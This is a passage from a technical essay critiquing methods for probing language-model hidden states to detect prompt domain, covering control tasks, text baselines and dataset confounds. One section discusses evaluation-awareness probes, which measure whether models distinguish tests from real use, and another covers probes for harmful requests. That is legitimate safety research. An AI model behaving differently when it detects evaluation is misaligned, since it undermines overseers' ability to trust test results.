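A trace that pooled over all the tokens of a prompt would depend heavily on the prompt's length. If the first token has one coordinate of 1,000 and all other coordinates in the prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the pooled standard deviation in 3,072 dimensions is 2.7 for a prompt of 50 tokens and 1.3 for one of 500, because the single large value is averaged over ten times as many coordinates. Law questions in MMLU are much longer than mathematics questions, so the two would get very different traces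 even if the model treated their content identically. Anyone repeating the experiment should say which tokens went into the trace and, ideally, drop the first token.

### Prompt length, final tokens and the next word

Prompt length could still affect last-token states through attention. Attention weights sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average, and averages of many unrelated vectors are short. If a token attended equally to 50 unrelated vectors of length 1, the result would have a length of about 0.14, compared with 0.045 for 500 vectors. Real attention is much less even, and much of it goes to the first token, so the effect is probably weaker and could differ between layers. But long and short prompts could still receive different updates, so similar question lengths could produce the overlap between mathematics and medicine.

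The law traces in Llama2-7B may vary for a similar reason. The legal material that Hipolito Garcia and colleagues collected ranges from multiple-choice questions to extracts from Supreme Court opinions. They suggest that the model is sensitive to the characteristics of legal texts, but differences in length and layout might be enough to explain the variability.

The final token is a less likely explanation for differences between domains, at least within MMLU. The MMLU prompts that the paper prints for mathematics, medicine and law all end in "Answer:", so any gap between those domains must come from the earlier text. Prompts from other datasets end differently, so two domains there could differ in trace simply because their last tokens differ.

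What the model is about to write may also matter, particularly in the last layer. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) identifies 28 last-layer coordinates in Mistral-7B that are extreme for most inputs, unlike massive activations, which appear only at certain tokens. If 28 of 4,096 coordinates were ten times as large as the typical spread of the rest, they would raise the standard deviation by about 30%. In most of the eight models tested, these coordinates push the model towards frequent words such as "the", and their values tend to vary with how common the predicted word is. A prompt that calls for a number and one that calls for a sentence beginning with "The" might therefore have different final-layer traces for reasons of style. This should matter much less in multiple-choice prompts, where the answer is a letter whatever the subject. Most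 of these coordinates are also unremarkable in earlier layers, so they can't explain gaps in the middle layers.

The gaps between domains may still be real. Legal wording may well produce hidden states with larger or smaller norms than medical wording does, even at equal prompt length. The published curves cannot show whether this happens, because domain, length and source vary together in them. A more useful test would take legal and medical questions with the same template and number of tokens, train a classifier on the trace of each prompt, and report its accuracy on new prompts. Training the same classifier on prompt length alone would show how much the trace adds to that accuracy.

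### The traces after fine-tuning

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues also compared traces before and after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of texts). They used public versions of Phi-3-mini tuned for mathematics, medicine and emotional conversation, and of Llama2-7B tuned for finance, law and medicine. The traces of the medical and emotional versions of Phi-3-mini looked like scaled copies of the original's. In Llama2-7B, the domains stayed distinct in the finance and law versions but overlapped more in the medical one. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is robust, but note that they did not control the fine-tuning.

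The mathematics version of Phi-3-mini is a poor comparison with the baseline. Judging by the checkpoints' names, it started from the variant that accepts 4,000 tokens, while the baseline is the variant that accepts 128,000. Any difference between their traces could therefore come from the starting model.

For the others, any light retraining would probably produce similar traces. Oh and colleagues plotted the largest and median coordinate sizes at each layer for several models and their instruction-tuned versions, and the curves had almost the same shape. In Llama-2-7B, the five weights most responsible for massive activations were the same before and after tuning. Chen and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 in the same way. The overall maximum stayed at 7,968 in the smallest model, rose from 13,248 to 13,312 in the middle one, and fell from 30,848 to 22,144 in the largest, with the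 changes mainly in late layers. Neither study sorted prompts by domain. The size of hidden states is set largely during pretraining, and short fine-tuning seems to change it little.

The vectors can also change greatly even when one trace is a scaled copy of another. Fine-tuning could turn the hidden states for medical questions in a completely new direction without changing the trace, as long as their length stayed the same. To find out whether the domain information survived, one would train a probe on the original model's hidden states and apply it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's hidden states.

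## Classifying the domain from full hidden vectors, and from the words alone

A trace keeps little more than the length of a hidden state. To use its direction as well, researchers train a classifier on the whole vector, and these classifiers are often more than 90% accurate. That accuracy is weaker evidence that the model represents the property than it may seem, because a classifier given only the words of the prompt can also do very well, and domain is unusually easy to identify from words.

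### Choosing the classifier and its input

The simplest option is a nearest-centroid classifier. It averages the hidden states of each domain's training prompts to get a centroid μ(c), then assigns a new prompt to the domain whose centroid is closest. Expanding the squared distance gives:

|h − μ(c)|² = |h|² − 2 μ(c) · h + |μ(c)|²

The first term is the same for every domain, so the closest centroid is the one with the largest μ(c) · h − |μ(c)|² / 2. This is a linear probe whose weights are the centroid. With two classes, only the difference between the centroids matters. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) includes this version, which has no settings to tune, among its probes.

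Logistic regression chooses its weights to separate the training prompts, so it can discount directions in which prompts of the same class vary a lot. The direction it learns can therefore differ greatly from the direction between the class centroids. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared the two directions on 549 questions that Qwen3-1.7B either refused or answered wrongly. They were 63 degrees apart, because the wrong answers were spread out along roughly the same line that joined the centroids.

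A small neural network puts a hidden layer between the vector and the scores. It computes W2 · g(W1 · h), where W1 and W2 are learned matrices and g sets negative numbers to zero. It can separate classes that no weighted sum can, such as a domain made of two clusters on opposite sides of another domain. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains both a linear classifier and a small network on each layer, and compares them to judge whether a model encodes a property linearly. The drawback of the network is that it can compute more of the distinction between classes itself, rather than relying on what the language model has already computed.

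Hipolito Garcia and colleagues trained a small network on the states from all 32 layers of Phi-3-mini. Each prompt gave 98,304 numbers, and they had 4,000 training prompts. A hidden layer of just 100 units would have 9.8 million weights on this input. Using all layers avoids having to choose one, but it makes overfitting easier and hides which layer the information came from. Kazei instead compressed each state to 16 numbers before fitting a linear probe.

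For a linear probe, scoring every token and averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the hidden states and scoring once, because a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sums. This follows from the formula that Kramár and colleagues give for mean-pooled probes. If the probe is a small neural network, the two results can differ. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged over the last eight tokens, a compromise between using only the last token and using the whole prompt.

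Tsatsos chose the layer separately for each split of the data, using only training prompts so that the test prompts couldn't influence the choice. Kazei reported the best of 29 layers and warned that a lead of one or two points over a baseline therefore means little.

### Genre probes and the random-weight control

The closest published work to a domain probe on full vectors may be the genre probe in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 669 prompts to elicit different kinds of text from an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. GPT-4 Turbo cut the output into chunks and labelled each one as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code, and people then removed mislabelled passages. The researchers report 3,914 chunks, but their class counts add up to 3,238, perhaps because of those removals. They ran the chunks through Mistral-7B,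 averaged each layer's vectors over the tokens, and trained several standard classifiers on 80% of the data.

The researchers scored the classifiers by macro F1. The F1 for one class is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of chunks given that label that belong to the class, and recall R is the share of the class's chunks that the classifier finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The best score was 0.98 on the synthetic chunks and 0.71 on CORE, a corpus of web pages whose categories the researchers merged into eight. A classifier that always answered "news report", the most common CORE category, would be right 30% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.06.

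The 0.98 is probably slightly too high. The researchers tried many classifiers at many layers and mention no validation set. With fewer than 800 test chunks, the best combination could easily score a percentage point too high by chance. The task was also easy, since code looks very different from a story. CORE requires finer distinctions, such as between opinion and persuasion.

As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues replaced all of Mistral-7B's parameters with random numbers and trained the same classifiers on the randomized model's vectors. The classifiers scored higher with the real model's vectors on both datasets. The researchers had argued in advance that such a result would show the classifiers relied on "true representations in activations" and not on spurious correlation.

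The scores fell when Mistral's weights were random, so training must have made genre easier to extract. The control therefore rules out the possibility that a flexible classifier could reach the same score from any fixed scrambling of the text.

But the control does much less to rule out spurious correlation. Before the first layer, a random model gives each word w a random vector e(w), so the average over a chunk of n tokens is the sum of e(w) × count(w) / n over the vocabulary. This average encodes the chunk's word frequencies, compressed from about 32,000 numbers into 4,096, and the later random layers distort them further. The random model is therefore roughly a classifier based on blurred word counts, and beating it doesn't show that a probe uses more than words. Any accidental clue in the text, such as a stock opening phrase, is also easier to extract from a trained model than from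 a random one, because the trained model's vectors already group related words together.

Randomising part of a model can separate the effect of its trained word vectors from that of the layers above. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept the trained word vectors of ELMo, a language model that predates the transformers discussed so far, and randomised everything above them. A probe for parts of speech was 91.3% accurate on the word vectors alone, 95.7% with random layers on top, and 97.8% with trained layers. For classifying the relation between two phrases, the figures were 55.8%, 69.1% and 75.2%. In both tasks, random layers supplied about two thirds of the improvement over word vectors by mixing in information from neighbouring words.

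### Control tasks and selectivity

Another way to check a probe is to see how well it learns labels that mean nothing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns one of 45 tags to each word. For the control task they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave it to all occurrences of that word. *Deposit* might be an adverb everywhere. No knowledge of grammar helps with this, so the probe has to learn the list. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, they found:

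| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the large network learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off part of the input during training, but it did not reliably help. Layers can also compare differently on selectivity than on accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than the first but 5.4 points more selective.

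The method needs adapting for prompts, because if every prompt got its own random domain, no probe could predict the labels of unseen prompts, and every probe would look perfectly selective. The random labels must be assigned to groups that appear in both the training and the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, with an average lead in AUROC of about 0.28 in the Llama model tested and 0.26 in the Qwen model.

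MMLU's natural groups are its subtasks. Randomly assigning the 29 named subtasks to four made-up domains and training the same probe on those would show whether the real grouping is any easier to learn.

Low selectivity does not always mean that the probe memorised the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones, although the paper's other tests had ranked the same method as the most selective. The paper considers the explanation that hidden states can themselves carry a random labelling, because they identify the word and the label depends only on the word. In the MMLU case, high accuracy on pretend domains would likewise show that the states identify the subtask, but not necessarily that the probe memorised anything. Either way, that accuracy would weaken the claim about the four domains.

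### Measuring effort in bits

Accuracy at the end of training also hides how many examples a probe needed. Voita and Titov measure this with a thought experiment about communication. Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs log2 K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. With t(1) labels in the first block, the total is:

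L = t(1) × log2 K − sum of log2 P(correct label) over all later labels

P comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. A label adds one bit to the total if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and almost nothing if the probe gave it a probability near 1. The total is small when the probe learns quickly and predicts well.

As an invented example, suppose we have 4,000 prompts from four domains. Sending the labels without a probe takes 8,000 bits. The first 100 labels take 200 bits with either method below. A probe on hidden states then takes 0.5 bits for each of the next 400 labels and 0.25 for each of the last 3,500, for a total of 200 + 200 + 875 = 1,275 bits. A word-count classifier takes 1.2 bits for each of the middle 400 labels and the same as the probe for the rest, for a total of 200 + 480 + 875 = 1,555 bits. Both might finish with the same accuracy, but the labels are easier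 to learn from the hidden states.

Code length corrected some misleading accuracies in ELMo. On the word-vector layer, a network with two hidden layers had a code length of 173 kilobits for real tags and 302 for random ones, so the random tags were much harder to learn, even though accuracy was higher on them (96.3% against 93.7%). In the comparison between trained and randomised layers, part-of-speech accuracies were 97.8% and 95.7%, and code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

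### What a hidden state can add to the text

A language model computes its hidden states from the text, so they contain no information about the domain that the text lacks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove this for BERT. They conclude that learning a task and finding it encoded in a representation are the same thing, and that researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. This conclusion is reasonable for estimating how much information a representation contains, but less helpful for measuring how easily one can extract it.

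They do offer a useful comparison, called the gain, which is the information about a label in the full representation minus the information left after a transformation removes part of that representation. When they kept only the word's identity and removed its context, they measured a gain for part-of-speech tags in only five of eleven languages, so the word alone was enough in most of them. For the grammatical relation between two words, they found a gain in every language, but BERT contained at most 12% more information than the word-only control.

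Text-only classifiers make the same kind of comparison for prompts. The simplest is a bag-of-words classifier, which replaces a prompt with a count for each word in the vocabulary and ignores word order. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. In its basic form, it multiplies the count of a word that occurs in n of N prompts by log(N/n). If *the* occurs in 900 of 1,000 prompts and *tenant* in 10, the multipliers are 0.105 and 4.6, so one occurrence of *tenant* counts as much as 44 of *the*. A logistic regression on these numbers is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, but with one weight per word. Variants also count pairs of adjacent words, or short sequences of characters so that *tenant* and *tenancy* share features.

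A different kind of baseline uses sentence embeddings, which come from a separate, usually smaller neural network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. If a probe on the large model's hidden states does no better than a classifier on these embeddings, the property may well be easy to extract from the text, but the result doesn't show that the large model represents it any better than the smaller network does.

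### Labels for which hidden states beat the words

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compared linear probes on hidden states with text classifiers, using requests to an AI agent. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether carrying it out would change something, such as a booking. A classifier had to get all three labels right, which guessing would achieve 12.5% of the time. They trained the probes on last-token states from 1,600 requests and the text classifiers on the same requests, then used 160 others to choose the probe layer for each label.

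| Classifier | Main test, 920 requests | Misleading wording, 220 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings (E5) | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |

The misleading requests contain words that suggest the wrong label. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. On requests with misleading cues about processing, the word-count classifier was right 44% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the probe was right 67% of the time. Probes on three other models gave similar results, with accuracies of 92.5% to 94.8% on the main test and 58.2% to 62.3% on the misleading test.

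This is good evidence that the probes use more than individual words, though they also use surface cues, since misleading wording lowered the Llama probe's score by 34 points. The selection of the misleading requests may also have helped the probes. GPT-5 wrote the requests, and Choo and colleagues kept those that passed a check in which Claude Sonnet 5 predicted the labels independently. Wording that doesn't mislead one language model may be less likely to mislead a probe trained on another model's hidden states.

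*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* found a larger gap on ordinary test data. It uses 1,128 exam-style questions labelled by Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of mental work running from remembering a fact to creating something new. Linear probes on last-token states reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for TF-IDF, 62% for sentence embeddings and 16.7% for chance. The wording plainly carries much of the signal, because questions at the lowest level tend to contain "define" or "list" and those at the highest "design". Sentence embeddings may have done worse than word counts because they mainly capture a question's topic, which matters little here. The probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, while the text classifiers' errors were more scattered.

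The difference in question length between levels fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). The questions also came from two datasets, one of students' own queries and one of multiple-choice items, and a probe could have used any difference in how the levels were distributed between them. With six-fold cross-validation, each classifier had only 940 questions to learn from, and TF-IDF can learn nothing about a word that never appears in them. Almost every word appeared many times in the language model's own training data. More training data for the classifiers might close some of the gap, both in this study and in that of Choo and colleagues.

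Sentiment is perhaps the clearest example of a label that depends on how words combine. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for a probe transferred from another model and 0.83 for TF-IDF, and attributes the difference to phrases such as "not bad". Hidden states can also do better when the test data come from a different source than the training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than a probe on the evaluation datasets.

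### Labels for which the words are nearly enough

Other comparisons have found the opposite. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested whether classifiers could recover the strength of evidence for medical claims. A classifier using TF-IDF word counts scored 78.9, higher than one using the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the word counts lowered the score by 5.6 points, and none of the 22 models gained from the combination. Yet the hidden states beat a classifier built on claim length, hedging words and word frequency by 11.3 points. With only that baseline, they would have appeared to contain information beyond the surface of the text.

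The choice of test prompts can matter as much as the choice of baseline. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, a set of prompts whose safe and unsafe halves share alarming words, as in the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" Across four models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier. On prompts from another benchmark, the probes' AUROCs fell to 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier's fell to 0.64, so for one model the probe's lead was only 0.03. Tsatsos also cites a study of malicious prompts by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which simple word counts matched the probes.

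Because of results like these, Kazei recommends reporting a probe's margin over the strongest of several text baselines instead of its accuracy. In Qwen3-1.7B, probes predicting whether the model would answer a question correctly had a margin of at most three points, which was within the noise. For probes predicting whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer, the margin was 7.4 points, and in Gemma 2 2B it was 16.3. It makes sense that hidden states help more here, because a refusal depends on the model as well as on the question.

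### Why domain is a harder case for the claim

Neither the Bloom study nor that of Choo and colleagues labels domains, and their results don't easily apply to domain classification. Choo and colleagues tried to keep the subject of a request from revealing its label. Much of their data consists of sets of eight requests about the same situation, one for each combination of labels, so associating *hotel* with a particular label doesn't help a classifier. A domain label describes the subject itself, so the words in a prompt can reveal it. A question containing *tenant*, *landlord* and *deposit* is almost certainly legal, and one containing *anaemia* is medical.

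The gain of Pimentel and colleagues makes the difficulty precise. Let the transformation reduce a prompt to its word counts. The gain is then

H(domain | word counts) − H(domain | hidden state)

where H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the domain. The hidden state identifies the whole prompt, so the gain is simply the information about the domain that lies in the order of the words. Sort the words of the landlord question alphabetically and it is still obviously about law. For most exam questions the gain must be close to zero, whatever model we probe.

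The two classifiers could still differ in how easily they learn the domain. If *lessee* never appears in the training prompts, a word-count classifier has no weight for it, whereas a language model's vector for it is probably similar to its vector for *tenant*. A probe should therefore need fewer examples and classify prompts with unfamiliar terms more accurately. This advantage would be useful in practice, and comparing code lengths would measure it. But it would show that the model has learned which words are related, which is a weaker claim than that it recognises domains.

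No one appears to have published a supervised probe for prompt domain alongside a word-count baseline. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues argue that hidden states capture "fundamental domain characteristics rather than superficial textual features", but they tested only neural alternatives: a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a router based on sentence embeddings, and classification by the language model itself. Each method selected a model to answer the questions, and they scored the method by that model's accuracy, not by how often the method identified the right domain. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues report no word-count baseline for genre either.

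The closest comparison is Aharoni and Goldberg's unsupervised clustering experiment. LDA, a classic method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, matched the source corpus for only 24% of sentences, against 88% for BERT and 15% for random assignment. This is weak evidence against word counts, because LDA had only the 10,000 sentences to learn from, as Aharoni and Goldberg point out, and supervised word-count classifiers are much stronger than unsupervised ones. Pretrained word vectors, averaged without regard to order, did far better than LDA. With 15 clusters instead of five, they reached 73%, compared with 83% for GPT-2 and 73% for XLNet, another transformer.

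The missing baseline would take minutes to run on the MMLU questions, and it would probably be almost as accurate as any probe. A more demanding test would borrow the idea behind XSTest and use prompts whose vocabulary suggests the wrong domain. "A surgeon operates without consent and damages a nerve. Who has to prove what?" is a legal question in largely medical words. "A judge collapses in court with chest pain and a raised troponin. What is the likeliest diagnosis?" is a medical question in a legal setting. Someone would have to write several hundred such prompts before training any classifier, so that the choice of prompts favoured neither method, then compare a probe with word counts on all of them.

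## Separating domain from dataset and format

Even a probe that beats every text-only baseline may only be identifying which dataset a prompt came from. Suppose a researcher collects law prompts from four law datasets and medical prompts from four medical ones. A probe for "law" and a probe for "came from one of the four law datasets" have the same training and test labels, so they are the same probe. Its accuracy doesn't show whether it detects the domain or the datasets.

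Most of the prompts that Hipolito Garcia and colleagues used come from datasets that cover a single domain. To vary the prompt style, they drew on 12 sources, four each for law, medicine and mathematics. Nine are specialist datasets, such as CaseHOLD (holdings of cited court cases) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The other three are the law, biomedical and mathematics parts of MMLU, the only collection that covers all three domains. The specialist datasets also have their own layouts, so a probe could identify the domain by detecting the layout. For example, MedMCQA numbers its answer options from 0, and the PubMedQA example is just a question.

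Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, measured how much a similar overlap can inflate a result. They trained a neural network on mouse skull scans pooled from many studies to identify which of 16 mutations each mouse carried, and it was 84.8% accurate. But each mutation came from a single study, and a classifier given only records such as the study and the strain of mouse was 72.0% accurate. For telling mutants from controls, the network scored 87.2%, and a classifier given only the name of the study scored 87.4%.

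Of the network's 20 mistakes, 18 were between mutations that one study had examined in the same strain. About half of the 20 confused related mutations, but this may not reflect biology, because laboratories tend to study related genes together. Similarly, if one exam had supplied both the jurisprudence and international law questions, a domain probe that confused the two subjects could be responding to their shared source rather than their similarity. Fake-news detection has a similar problem. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors based on writing style did much worse once a text's source no longer indicated whether it was true.

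### Perfect accuracy for reasoning type and for dataset

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, built a complete overlap of this kind on purpose. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and treated each benchmark as one type of reasoning:

| Benchmark | Reasoning label | Task | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | deductive | logic problems about a short passage | 4 |
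| ARC-Challenge | inductive | science questions | 4 |
| αNLI | abductive | choosing the better explanation of two observations | 2 |

One study put 750 questions into a single template, ran them through Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, and trained a linear probe on each layer's last-token states to identify which of three types of reasoning a question involved. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32, where the three groups also formed separate clusters with almost no overlap. These results don't establish that the model represents the three types of reasoning differently, because each type came from a different benchmark, so the reasoning labels and the benchmark labels divide the questions identically. A probe trained to name the benchmark was therefore also 100% accurate at layer 32.

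Sahoo and colleagues next tried to remove the effect of format. For each question, they recorded the benchmark (as three yes-or-no indicators), the number of options and the length of the model's response. They used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict each hidden state from these features. They then subtracted the prediction, leaving a residual, the part of the state that the features don't explain. Probes trained on the residuals were about 33.5% accurate for both reasoning type and benchmark, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

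### Why removing the source removes the label

The drop to chance would have happened whatever the hidden states contained. Take one coordinate of the state for four prompts, two about law from dataset A and two about medicine from dataset B:

| Prompt | Dataset | Value | Predicted from dataset | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| law 1 | A | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| law 2 | A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| medicine 1 | B | 7 | 8 | −1 |
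| medicine 2 | B | 9 | 8 | 1 |

A cut-off at 5 separates the original values perfectly. An ordinary regression on the dataset predicts each dataset's average, which is 2 for A and 8 for B. Subtracting these averages leaves −1 and 1 in both classes, so no cut-off classifies more than two of the four residuals correctly. The residuals would be the same if the medical values were 107 and 109, and whether the original gap came from legal content or from the word "Answer:" at the end of one dataset's prompts.

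The same thing happens with thousands of coordinates. Residuals average to zero within each dataset, so when each class is one dataset, all classes have the same mean. A logistic regression starting from zero weights gives each of K balanced classes a probability of 1/K, and the slope of its loss with respect to the weights of class c is proportional to:

(sum of h over all prompts) / K − (sum of h over the prompts of class c)

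Both terms are zero for the residuals. The loss is convex, so zero weights are optimal, and the probe can do no better than chance. Ridge regression subtracts slightly less than the full average, and cross-validation adds noise, which may explain the difference between 33.5% and 33.3%.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the source indicators may remove "genuine signal alongside format information". They suggest repeating the analysis with only option count and response length, but leave this to future work. Response length is also a doubtful control. The model writes its response after computing the last-token state, and if deduction takes more steps than choosing an explanation, length depends partly on the reasoning type. Subtracting it would then remove some of the signal the probe is meant to detect.

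Another of their tests suggests that much of the separation would survive the milder analysis. When they kept only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe was still almost perfect. The two also shared a template, so layout in the narrow sense explains little of the difference between them. Other possible explanations include subject, vocabulary, the presence of a passage and the type of reasoning. The study therefore shows that this design cannot separate reasoning type from dataset. The paper's title goes further than that, because "dataset" covers everything that differs between the three benchmarks, including reasoning.

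### Option counts, written reasoning and steering

The result for option count alone looks like an error. Sahoo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on only the number of options and report 33.3% accuracy. They take this to confirm that a probe can easily exploit the number of options, but a classifier that always gives the same answer would also score 33.3%. A better rule would call every two-option question abductive, which is always right, and every four-option question deductive, which is right half the time. It would get 250 + 250 = 500 of the 750 questions right, or 66.7%, which would have supported their argument better. A working logistic regression should find this rule or an equally good one, so either the fit failed or the input was wrong.

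They also checked whether the model's written reasoning varied with the task. They wrote a description of each type of reasoning and used the model's last-layer states to match each response to the most similar description. The match agreed with the benchmark's label for 42.5% of responses, which they call only marginally above the 33.3% expected by chance. But with several hundred responses, the standard error is less than two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. They had said in advance that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy to the task. By that criterion, the result is weak evidence of adaptation, although similar vocabulary in the responses and descriptions could also have produced it.

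The third test was steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Sahoo and colleagues took the direction from one group's average state to another's at layer 32 and added it at every token, on questions the model had previously answered wrongly. For comparison, they added 20 random directions of the same length. The model then answered 40.0% of the questions correctly with the targeted direction and an average of 31.7% with the random ones. They calculate the p-value by counting the random directions that did at least as well, which were 5 of the 20:

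p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

The targeted direction was therefore not significantly better than a random one. But the test used at most 15 questions, so the gap of 8.3 points is about one question. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the targeted direction had to beat all of them to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. A test this small could easily miss a real effect, so it adds little evidence against separate representations of reasoning types.

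### Putting the same request into another format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) provides stronger evidence about format because it changes a prompt's format while keeping its origin the same. It studies evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers usually train probes for this ability on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Some earlier studies used simple controls. For instance, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, but these classifiers can miss differences in layout.

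Devbunova combined each of two contexts with each of two formats. The chat messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote some of them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For tests in a casual format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. The "standard" probe was trained only on the first and third groups in the table below, and the "paired" probe was trained on all four. The figures are for layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

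| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe says "evaluation" | Paired probe says "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual, opening lines | evaluation | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT, original | deployment | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT, rewritten | deployment | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format, labelling almost all the rewritten chat messages as evaluation and none of the MuTual lines. Prompt length was not the cause, since Devbunova had matched the lengths of the probe's two training groups. DeepSeek's writing style was not the cause either, because when DeepSeek rewrote messages in a formal, academic tone but kept their layout, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation. Other layers gave nearly the same results.

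One could object that adding four answer options to a user's request turns it into a test question, so calling it "evaluation" is not really a mistake. This objection matters for what can be concluded from the probe about evaluation awareness, but it matters less for domain, because a legal question is still about law when it has answer options.

### Is the paired probe reading the source?

Devbunova takes the fall from 94.5% to 7.2% as evidence that the paired probe learned the underlying context, but the probe could have learned the prompts' source instead. All the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, derive from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts do. Pairing removed the link between label and format but not the link between label and source. A probe that recognised the kinds of things ShareGPT users ask about, in either format, would produce the same results. The test prompts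 were a random 20% of the same collections, so results on them can't distinguish the two explanations.

Two other results favour the source explanation. First, MuTual's prompts are the opening lines of everyday dialogues, which contain nothing to suggest a test, so a probe that labels 100% of them "evaluation" has probably learned what MuTual lines look like. They are also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova did not match their length. Second, the paired probe labelled none of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. These datasets test how models respond to harmful requests, and they were the only evaluation datasets absent from training. This is weaker evidence, because a harmful request can look just like a real user's message, but it gives no sign that the probe works on new sources.

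A better test would add chat messages from a second collection, in both formats, and use them only for testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this. Its probe is built from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair gives the same task in an evaluation-style and a deployment-style framing, with the two versions matched for style, length and topic. The test prompts come from four separate datasets, including the chat collection WildChat. Researchers studying domain can't match prompts for topic, because two prompts on the same topic have the same domain, but they can match everything else.

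### Testing on a dataset the probe has never seen

Which tests are possible depends on how the labels and datasets overlap:

| Overlap | Example | Can one hold out a dataset? | Can one compare labels within a dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset per label, one label per dataset | the three benchmarks of Sahoo and colleagues | no | no |
| Several datasets per label, one label per dataset | the nine specialist datasets | yes | no |
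| One dataset per label, several labels per dataset | the related mutations of Schuler and Schuler | no | yes |
| Several datasets per label, some with several labels | the specialist datasets plus MMLU | yes | yes, within MMLU |

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues therefore have the right data for both tests. To hold out a dataset, one would train a domain probe on 11 of their 12 sources and test it on the remaining one, repeating this for each source. With CaseHOLD held out, the probe would have to recognise CaseHOLD prompts as legal when the only legal text in its training data was exam questions, Supreme Court opinions and EU legislation.

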